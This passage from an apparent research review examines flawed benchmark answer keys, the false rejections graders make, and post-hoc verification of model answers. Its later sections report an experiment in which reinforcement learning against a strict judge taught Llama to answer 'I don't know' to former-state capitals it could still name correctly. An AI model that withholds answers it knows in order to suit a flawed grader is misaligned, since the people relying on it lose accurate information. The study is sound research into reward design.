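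The method can find correct answers that strong models give but the key rejects, but it fails when strong models share a mistake. Land and Bikel flagged six GPQA questions whose expert-written keys they treated as correct. Weaker models had answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible alternative. The same pattern could appear when the key's answer is surprising but true, and a reviewer who trusted the flag would then replace that answer with the one the stronger models agreed on.

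*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses related statistics to flag questions that may be faulty, such as whether models that do well overall tend to miss a question. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures one main ability. Resisting an obvious but wrong answer may be a separate ability, so the method could also flag a valid question that tests it.

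### Judging the answer after the model gives it

Post-hoc verification is a more direct way to find false rejections. Annotators judge whether the model's answer is acceptable, instead of writing their own answer for a program to compare it with, so an answer that nobody anticipated can still pass.

In Ding and colleagues' study of Wikipedia links, workers could approve, replace or remove each link. They made 167,432 judgments for $6,520 and often approved a larger share of the programs' links than of the reference links. On one dataset, they approved 96.4% of the reference links, but the reference lacked nearly 65% of the entities that workers approved.

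Reviewers tend to approve the claims they are shown, so a study of surprising claims must include falsehoods as well as truths. If reviewers approve 90% of the truths and 60% of the falsehoods, their approval is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Specialized claims require expert reviewers, who cost far more than four cents a judgment.

An answer's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies models that judge answers to questions involving images. Having the judges answer a question themselves first raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to decide conservatively raised it by 25%. But a reviewer who has already chosen the conventional answer may be less willing to accept a surprising truth, and one told to be conservative may reject more truths. Researchers could assign some reviewers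 to answer first and others to judge directly, then compare their false rejection rates.

### A judge that doubted former states

Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. In one setting, the grader was so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct and the cutoff was above 98%.

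Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

These refusals can be used to calculate a version of the training effect. With another judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones, for a training effect of about −84 points. Strict grading alone explains part of this effect. When Yue and Vance graded with the answer key and added enough random rejections to produce the same amount of abstention, Llama still refused to give 50% of the former-state capitals. Any study of surprising truths needs a similar control.

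To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Llama hadn't forgotten the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented the model trained with the first judge from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of those it had refused. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal these refusals, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds.

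False rejections can therefore teach a model to withhold a whole category of correct answers. But these answers weren't surprising in any of the senses above. Rome is well documented, no expert would doubt it, and Llama gave it in all 32 samples before training. The judge's errors also spread because the questions were easy to recognize as one kind. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular false answer, the model mostly learned it only for that question. Surprising truths from many different fields may have no common feature that a model could learn to avoid, in which case the training effect would be much smaller.

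Whether a reward penalizes surprising truths depends on how surprise is defined. Instead of using a judge, Yue and Vance rewarded an answer only if at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model had agreed on it. Models trained this way kept about 90% of the capitals of former states that they had known. But if a surprising answer is one the model rarely gives, this reward rejects every surprising truth.
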